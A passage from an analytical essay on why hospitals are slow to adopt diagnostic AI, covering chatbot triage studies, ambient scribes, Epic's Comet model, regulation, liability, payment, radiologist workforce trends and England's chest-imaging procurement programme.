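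Scorers had to assign each free-text answer one of the four grades. Every supposed miss in the 50% row was advice to see a doctor the same day, which the scorers counted as "within 24 to 48 hours". Many answers told the patient to check something, such as blood sugar, and to go to an emergency department if it was high. The 52% is therefore a poor estimate of how often chatbots fail in ordinary use. The results don't show that ChatGPT Health performs well, because the researchers could not test it. It was unavailable where they work. It gave the less urgent answer in 15 of the 16 versions of the asthma case that listed only symptoms, though a doctor who reviewed a sample of the other models' answers thought same-day care was appropriate in that case.

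In ordinary use, the patient also has to supply the facts. Reuters' *Oxford study shows AI no better than other methods* (2026) covers a randomised trial in which people who consulted AI about symptoms made no better decisions than people who used other methods, such as an internet search. UCSF CODEX's *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM* describes what seems to be the same trial. The model was accurate when given the full case but much less accurate when people described the case themselves, partly because they omitted details and partly because they misread the answers.

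Users cannot rely on a chatbot's stated confidence either. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) reports 23 cases in which a chatbot underrated a psychiatric emergency. The chatbots stated high confidence in all 23 cases, and in 95.6% of all rated answers.

### Recording the visit

An ambient scribe is a program that records a consultation, turns the speech into text and drafts a note for the clinician to correct and sign. In the largest published rollout, clinicians used a scribe in more than 300,000 visits over ten weeks, according to *Transforming Cardiology with AI*. A scribe could capture a good deal of information that now goes unrecorded. If a daughter mentions that her father is "not himself", the transcript includes her words even if the doctor would never have typed them.

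Whether they reach the note is another matter. Suppose the software drafts the note from the transcript alone. If $Y$ is the diagnosis and $I(Y;\cdot)$ measures how much something reveals about it, then

$$I(Y;\text{note}) \le I(Y;\text{transcript}) \le I(Y;\text{recording})$$

because each step can lose information but cannot add any about this patient. The transcript loses the speaker's tone and the length of a pause. The note loses whatever the software treats as irrelevant, and *For the record* points out that deciding what to leave out takes judgement. The microphone never captured the patient's posture or visible distress in the first place, as *Beyond human ears* notes. A doctor who sees that a boy's eyes are glazed still has to say so aloud or type it.

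AI scribes often leave out information. All six products compared in *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes* omitted words or content. *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology* describes a trial in outpatient clinics where one doctor complained that the software had stressed the more minor problems. Of the staff who answered a survey, 47% had seen it invent content, such as drug allergies or a patient's weight. *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting* found such errors infrequent at one medical group, but relied on clinicians to check their own notes.

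AI scribes also copy interpreters' mistakes. In *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes*, interpreters made 20 errors in simulated visits. Of the two products tested, the first copied 11 of these errors into the note and the second copied 12. When the interpreter had misreported the patient's words, the first product copied the mistake in 8 of 10 cases and the second in all 10.

A camera can capture some of the missing information. *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations* tested a scribe with a camera on simulated conversations about patients' medicines. The scribe got 46 of 2,160 items wrong, only 10 of them through omission. However, recording the name and strength of a medicine is much easier than judging whether a face looks grey. A wearable sensor could record pulse and movement between visits, which would help most with patients who have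 almost no recent data on file.

Scribing software may also make notes less informative in one respect. When a hurried doctor takes the time to type "looks unwell", the effort is a sign of concern. If software writes a long note about every patient, a model can no longer learn much from what the doctor chose to mention, and a model trained on older notes may misinterpret the new ones.

### Training on more than a hundred million patients

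Epic, the record vendor whose first sepsis model performed so poorly, also collects records from 310 health systems. In *Generative Medical Event Models Improve with Scale*, Waxler, Blazek and colleagues (2025) trained models called Comet on 115 billion events from the records of 118 million patients, such as diagnoses, prescriptions and test results. Comet works like a language model, but it predicts the next event instead of the next word. To estimate a patient's risk, it generates many possible futures from the patient's history. If a stroke occurs in 5 of 100 simulated futures, the estimated risk of stroke is 5%.

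On 78 tasks, Comet generally matched or beat models built for each one, without any task-specific training. The exception was patients with high cholesterol, for whom simpler models better predicted later heart disease and strokes, and Waxler and colleagues do not know why. The largest version of Comet did better than the smaller ones. *Exploring Scaling Laws for EHR Foundation Models* (2025), an earlier study of emergency records, also found that accuracy improves predictably with model size.

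Pooling records from many hospitals helps with some of the gaps. Epic merges each patient's files from different health systems, so a test done at another hospital is less likely to appear missing if that hospital also contributes its data. A combination of findings that occurs twice a year at one hospital may appear thousands of times in the pooled data. Pooling should also reduce the effect of one hospital's unusual coding habits.

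Pooling records from many hospitals cannot average out errors that every hospital shares, such as a disease that doctors everywhere tend to miss. Comet is scored on predicting later entries in the same records, so its score can rise with size even if those entries are wrong in the same way everywhere.

### The case that the limits are temporary

Optimists can point out that AMIE listed diagnoses about as well as the clinic's staff despite having little information, and that most of what it lacked could technically be captured. Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues note that language models can already interpret images and extract information from records, and that a microphone in the room could pick up examination findings that a doctor speaks aloud. Some of the clinic's appointments were remote, so some doctors couldn't touch the patient either.

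The models are also improving quickly. Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues found that, on the same 70 published cases, GPT-4 gave the right or a very close diagnosis in 72.9% and o1-preview, an early version of o1, in 88.6%. Developers have since released several newer generations. Even if clinicians' skill is tacit, that alone does not prevent a program that receives the same signs from making the diagnosis.

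This case lacks a trial in which a program with a camera, a microphone and the full record diagnoses patients who have not been through triage, and researchers measure how much each extra input improves the diagnosis. AMIE's patients had already been through triage, and the Kenyan trial could not show that patients were better off.

### The case that some limits will last

Some signs are hard to turn into data. A doctor pressing on a painful belly feels the muscles tighten and decides where to press next based on what the patient has just said. Smells are also hard to record. One of Fraile Navarro and colleagues' scenarios described a diabetic patient with fruity breath, a sign of ketoacidosis, and every model recommended the emergency department every time. But the models had this clue because someone had typed it into the scenario, and a patient alone at home may not notice his own breath.

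Other facts are missing because patients do not volunteer them. Dworkin's patient admitted to taking cocaine only after the anaesthetist had doubted his answer and frightened him. Fewer than half of the patients who used AMIE felt that it would keep their information confidential or that it seemed honest, though actors had rated it higher on trust. Attitudes may change. These patients viewed AI more favourably after the chat than before, and some studies suggest that people confide more in a machine than in a doctor. But sensors cannot show what a test would have found in an untested patient.

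Those who doubt that the missing information can be captured have not shown how often touch, smell or a doctor's presence changes the diagnosis once a program has the history, the test results and the images. Alur and colleagues tested whether doctors' judgement added anything to an algorithm's predictions for patients with internal bleeding. Researchers could run the same test on a program that also receives everything a camera and a microphone can capture. If the examining doctor's judgement added nothing to that program's predictions, the information it still lacked would matter little for diagnosis.

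## Explanations of slow adoption that do not depend on data

A diagnostic program could go unused even if it received everything a doctor sees and hears, because its maker cannot get permission to sell it, nobody pays for it or no insurer will cover its mistakes. The last step of the argument from data assumes that doctors and hospitals adopt diagnostic models less because the models are unreliable, but there are several other possible explanations.

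### Barriers that economists name

Goldfarb and Teodoridis name four barriers to AI adoption in hospitals: the limits of the algorithms, limited access to data, regulation and misaligned incentives. They also say that slow adoption may be justified.

According to Agrawal, Gans and colleagues (2024), in *Introduction to "The Economics of Artificial Intelligence"*, the book by health economists gives similar reasons for slow adoption in its four main chapters, which cover physicians' incentives, hospital management, data and regulation. In the data chapter, Mullainathan and Obermeyer, who studied heart attack testing, complain that outsiders cannot get hold of the records. Researchers typically need an appointment at the hospital that holds them, and even professors at a university affiliated with the hospital usually don't qualify. This barrier would remain even if the records were accurate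 and clinicians wrote down everything they noticed.

### Regulation, privacy and liability

The FDA requires more evidence for software that works alone than for software that assists a physician. Mousa explains in *AI isn't replacing radiologists* that the maker of an assistive tool only has to show that the tool performs as well as one already on the market, while the maker of an autonomous tool must also show that it will reject images it cannot handle. IDx-DR, one of the few autonomous tools on sale, looks for eye damage caused by diabetes. It can be used only on adults not already diagnosed with this damage, and it must stop and refer the patient to an eye specialist if the photographs are poor.

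Stern, who wrote the chapter on regulation, thinks good regulation can encourage adoption, but that uncertainty about the rules and a review process poorly suited to frequently changing software hinder it. The FDA now lets developers describe planned updates in advance, which should help. But *Beyond the Algorithm*, an analysis on a law firm's website, argues that overseeing a product throughout its life raises barriers to entry and concentrates the market.

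Europe has gone further towards autonomous reading. Blake (2026), in *Imaging AI Tools Now Triage 14 Conditions and File Reports*, writes that a program from the company Vara gained a certificate in September 2026, covering 32 countries, that allows it to report normal breast screening examinations without a radiologist reading them.

Privacy law matters mostly earlier, when developers need records to train a model. Gichoya, a radiologist who comments in the economists' book, points to the legal and reputational risks hospitals run when they share data. Baily and Kane (2025), in *AI in the Health Care Sector*, add that patients may fear leaks.

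The liability explanation concerns who pays when a program is wrong. Diagnostic errors account for about a third of American malpractice payouts, according to Mousa, and insurers often limit their cover to readings that a licensed physician has reviewed. They worry that one faulty program can harm many patients at once. If 1,000 doctors each have a 1% chance a year of falling into a bad habit that harms 10 patients, an insurer can expect about 100 injured patients a year, and usually between 70 and 130. If all 1,000 doctors rely on one program with a 1% chance a year of a fault that harms 10 patients per doctor, the average is still 100, but the insurer faces 10,000 claims in a year when the fault occurs.

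Liability could eventually speed adoption instead. In *Your A.I. Radiologist Will Not Be With You Soon* (Lohr, 2025), John Halamka of the Mayo Clinic, a large American health system, predicts that within five years it will be malpractice not to use AI.

### Payment and daily work

Regulators assess whether a tool works, but insurers and hospitals decide separately whether it is worth paying for. Jain, Cheatham and colleagues (2024), in *Why AI Is Good for Our Health but May Hurt Our Wallets*, argue that this gap keeps adoption low. They cite a study of insurance claims in which only two of more than 500 authorised AI devices, one for assessing coronary artery disease and one for diabetic eye disease, had over 10,000 paid claims in four years. However, claims understate use because hospitals file none for tools they buy from their own budgets.

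Under fee-for-service payment, a hospital earns money for each test or treatment, so a good tool can reduce its income. A model that identified unnecessary heart tests, for example, would save insurers money but lose the hospital revenue. Three commentators in the economists' book, who have developed and introduced more than 15 AI tools at Duke Health in North Carolina, say that most such tools bring a hospital no financial gain. But Sahni and colleagues, who also contributed to the book, reject the idea that physicians' payment is the main barrier and blame management.

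Tools also have to fit into the working day. Imaging Technology News' *Taming AI Sprawl in Radiology* (2026) describes a radiologist reading one chest scan with three programs. One writes its findings into the image archive, another posts a risk score to its own worklist, and a third needs a separate login. Each has its own definition of "urgent". In Imaging Technology News' *Can AI Solve Radiology's Efficiency Crisis?* (2026), Curtis Langlotz of Stanford University says detection tools can slow radiologists down, because somebody has to check which findings are real.

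Adoption is slow partly because most imaging tools look for a single finding, so a radiologist would need dozens to cover an ordinary day's work. That may be changing. Reuter (2026), in *Aidoc wins breakthrough nod for AI that reads chest X-rays*, reports that the FDA has given "breakthrough" status to a feature that would draft reports covering more than 100 findings. The status speeds up the FDA's review but does not authorise the product.

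### Trial evidence and professional interest

Some people attribute slow adoption to a shortage of good trials. Jain and colleagues cite research that found most authorised devices had been tested only retrospectively before clearance. Mousa notes that, among imaging models authorised in 2024 whose makers reported the number of test sites, 38% were tested at a single hospital. On this view, hospitals are sensible to be cautious, and more trials would speed up adoption.

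Another explanation is that physicians protect their own work. In their chapter on incentives, Dranove and Garthwaite argue that automated diagnosis could move much of a physician's practice to cheaper staff, but that its success depends on physicians' cooperation. The profession's public position is more welcoming. In *What the AMA CEO Said About AI at the HLTH USA Conference* (Southwick, 2026), the head of the American Medical Association says that AI will not replace doctors but that they will have to accept using it.

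Hospital executives don't see physicians as the main obstacle either. *Adoption of artificial intelligence in healthcare* (Poon, Lemak and colleagues, 2025) reports a late-2024 survey in which 43 non-profit American health systems ranked six barriers. Only 17% put low use by clinicians among the top two. Immature tools came first, at 77%, followed by cost at 47% and uncertainty about regulation at 40%.

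The 77% figure is the best evidence for the last step of the argument from data, since it suggests that the tools are not good enough. But "immature" could also mean that a tool is too narrow or hard to connect to other software, and the survey included no question about whether poor records were to blame.

### What physicians say they need

In its 2026 survey, the AMA asked physicians what would help them adopt AI tools. Validation of safety and efficacy by a trusted organisation, with monitoring afterwards, was important to 88%, and assurances about data privacy were important to 86%. Cover under ordinary malpractice insurance was also among the top requirements. Fewer physicians cared whether their leaders recommended a tool (48%) or whether other physicians used it (44%).

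In a separate question, physicians ranked seven regulatory actions. Clear rules on liability came first (average rank 3.0), and 31% of physicians put them at the top. Monitoring of products after sale was close behind (3.4). The question offered only regulatory actions, so the result does not show that physicians care more about liability than about whether a tool works.

The demand for validation is compatible with the argument that data problems slow adoption, because doubts about a model's inputs are a good reason to want proof that it works. A model with perfect data would still raise concerns about privacy and malpractice cover. Physicians' use of AI has grown steeply since 2023, even though they are still asking for clear liability rules.

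### Hinton's prediction about radiologists

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind modern image recognition, said people should stop training radiologists because it was "completely obvious" that AI would do better than them within five years, or ten at most.

The number of active radiologists in the United States has grown by about 10% in ten years, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete*. Their average pay reached $571,000 in 2025, and employers were advertising 7,469 radiology posts in May 2026, 1,470 of them open for more than 60 days. The Mayo Clinic has 55% more radiologists than in 2016. Radiology Business' *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner's prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete* reports that the American College of Radiology expects the national supply to grow by another 26% over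 30 years. Hospitals also struggle to find the technologists who take the images. The San Francisco Bay Area has about 600 fewer than a labour market of its size would normally have, according to Jones (2026), in *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists*.

Hinton told Lohr that he had spoken too broadly in 2016, that he had meant only the analysis of images, and that he was wrong about the timing but not the direction. The economist Joshua Gans, who was in the audience, similarly distinguishes whether AI can read a scan, which was within Hinton's expertise, from whether to stop training radiologists, which depended on many things that were not.

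One explanation that does not depend on data is how radiologists spend their time. In a 2012 study of three hospitals, which Mousa cites, radiologists spent 36% of their time reading images and the rest on tasks such as supervising scans, advising other doctors and teaching. The number of scans has also grown, and radiologists' caseloads rose by 25% between 2018 and early 2025.

Suppose a program halves the time needed to read each scan, while all of a radiologist's work grows by 25% with the number of scans. The total workload, compared with the original, is then

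$$1.25 \times (0.18 + 0.64) = 1.025$$

so hospitals would need slightly more radiologists than before. For radiologists who work remotely and spend 90% of their time reading, the result is 1.25 × (0.45 + 0.10) = 0.69, and hospitals would need almost a third fewer. The 36% may be out of date, since remote reading is now common.

Payment rules also protect the job. Medicare and Medicaid, the public insurance programmes for older people and people on low incomes, pay for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final reading.

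The number of radiologists is a poor measure of how much AI they use. The Mayo Clinic uses more than 250 AI models, many of them in radiology, and kept hiring radiologists. One of its programs measures the volume of a patient's kidneys, which used to take a radiologist 15 to 30 minutes by hand. Radiologists now get the figure with one click and still interpret the scan.

### Good images that hospitals were slow to use

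If data problems fully explained slow adoption, hospitals should adopt imaging tools fairly easily, because a scan contains most of what a radiologist uses. A programme in England is a good test of this because it also removed several other obstacles. In 2023 the health service gave £21 million to help 66 hospital trusts adopt AI for chest X-rays and CT scans. Suppliers had to meet the regulator's requirements before they could bid, and staff read each image themselves before looking at the program's result.

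Ramsay, Crellin and colleagues (2025) followed the programme in *Procurement and early deployment of artificial intelligence tools for chest diagnostics*. The tools were due to go live from December 2023. By November 2024 they were running in 24 of the 66 trusts, and by June 2025 in 43.

Most of the causes were mundane. Groups of trusts chose a tool together but had no authority to sign contracts on their members' behalf. Losing bidders disputed the decisions, in some cases with legal challenges. Some of the people choosing between bids felt they knew too little about AI to judge them. Staff at each trust, who were already stretched, then had to connect the tool to the trust's own imaging software. Ramsay and colleagues list the availability and quality of local data as one difficulty among many. Two-thirds of the trusts did get the tools, so good images and public money may have made adoption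 likely without making it quick.

The American survey by Poon and colleagues shows a similar mixture. Imaging was the most widely deployed clinical use of AI, with 90% of health systems using it in at least some areas. Yet only 19% of those working on AI for diagnosis reported a high degree of success, compared with 53% for clinical documentation. (The 19% is five health systems.)

Slow adoption in pathology is harder to explain by problems with data. A pathologist diagnoses disease from a tissue slide, so the input is about as complete as it is in radiology, but only 24% of the same health systems had deployed AI for pathology. One likely reason is that slides are glass, so a hospital must buy scanners and change its routine before a program can read them.

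### A weak tool that hospitals adopted

Hospitals adopted Epic's first sepsis model and the program that used cost as a stand-in for illness, though both were unreliable. The argument from data implies that they would have rejected such tools. An older example shows that payment can also influence adoption.

In 1998 the FDA approved software that marked suspicious spots on mammograms. Early studies were promising, and from 2001 Medicare paid about $7 more for each screening mammogram when the radiologist used it. By 2010, radiologists were using the software for about 74% of American mammograms.

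Mousa describes a study of 430,000 mammograms from 43 clinics, seven of which had started using software to help read them. Those seven did 20% more biopsies than before but found no more cancer. Medicare stopped paying extra for the software's use in 2018. Slower adoption would have spared many women a needless biopsy, so Goldfarb and Teodoridis's point that slow adoption may be justified applies here.

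### The advantage of the leading record vendor

Chang and colleagues found that in 2024, 90% of hospitals using the leading vendor's record software had predictive AI, compared with 50% of other hospitals. Missing data seems unlikely to explain this gap, because a worry that a nurse doesn't record is missing whichever company supplied the software.

The leading vendor's customers may have a higher adoption rate because they are larger or more likely to belong to a hospital group. If every independent hospital in the survey used another vendor, and only group membership affected adoption, the rate would be about 60% among the other vendors' customers and 86% among the leading vendor's. Membership alone could therefore explain at most 26 points of the 40-point gap. Size alone cannot explain the whole gap either, because even small hospitals had a rate of 59%, above the other vendors' 50%. Size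 and membership together might explain more.

Hospitals' uses of predictive AI also vary with its source. Of the hospitals that got at least some of it from their record vendor, 53% used it to recommend treatments, compared with 16% of those that relied only on other sources.

The job advertisements fit this explanation, since the 126 hospitals that sought AI skills had more employees than other hospitals and were in larger cities. Goldfarb and Teodoridis point out that computers and the business internet, which did not depend on nurses' records, also spread first through big firms in big cities.

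### Predictions and exceptions

Each explanation implies something about which tools should spread first, and each has exceptions.

| Explanation | Tools that should spread first | A case that fits | A case that does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor data | Those with complete inputs | Breast screening software | Pathology software |
| Regulation | Those that need no authorisation | AI scribes | Hundreds of authorised devices with few paid claims |
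| Liability | Those that leave the decision to a physician | Assistive imaging tools | General chatbots, which physicians use without clear liability rules |
| Payment | Those that earn a fee | Mammogram software after 2001 | Inpatient risk scores, which earn no separate fee |
| Daily work | Those built into existing software | The leading vendor's models | Imaging tools with separate logins |
| Trial evidence | Those with good trials | AI-supported breast screening in Sweden | Epic's first sepsis model |
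| Professional interest | Those that do paperwork | Summaries of research | The Mayo Clinic's own radiology tools |

AI scribes are weak evidence for any single explanation. They may have succeeded because they do paperwork and generally need no authorisation, but the argument from data also predicts their success, because a scribe receives the conversation it has to write up. The English chest programme and the mammogram software are more useful because adoption in both went against what the argument from data predicts. English trusts were slow to start using tools that had good images to work from, while American radiologists widely used software that did not help them find more cancers.

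### How poor records raise the other barriers

The explanations also affect one another. Trials are the clearest example, because many rely on hospital records to count outcomes. If coders miss a share $m$ of true cases and wrongly record a share $f$ of healthy patients as cases, the difference that a trial sees between its two groups is

$$(1 - m - f)\,(p_1 - p_2)$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the true rates. Suppose a tool cuts a complication from 10% of patients to 8%. With perfect records, a trial would need about 3,200 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the benefit. If coders miss 30% of cases and wrongly record 2% of healthy patients, the difference shrinks from 2 points to 1.36, and the trial needs about 6,300 patients in each group. That assumes the errors are equally common in both groups. A tool that also changes what doctors write, as the software in Kenyan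 clinics may have done, could make the result misleading at any size.

Poor records also make it harder to rely on a model's approval. Hospitals record things differently, so a test at one hospital is weak evidence of how a model will perform at the next. Each hospital has to check the model again on its own patients, and small hospitals have the fewest people to do that.

Liability is harder to assign when a model contributes to a diagnosis. If a doctor's note describes a normal examination that never took place, and a model then rates the patient as safe, a court would have to divide the blame between the doctor, the hospital and the developer. Insurers especially fear errors that run through many hospitals' records, because the same program would repeat them at every hospital that used it.

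Payment and liability also cause some of what is missing or misleading in the records. Payment rules affect which diagnosis codes hospitals enter, and record vendors leave doctors' reasoning out of their software partly because they fear lawsuits.
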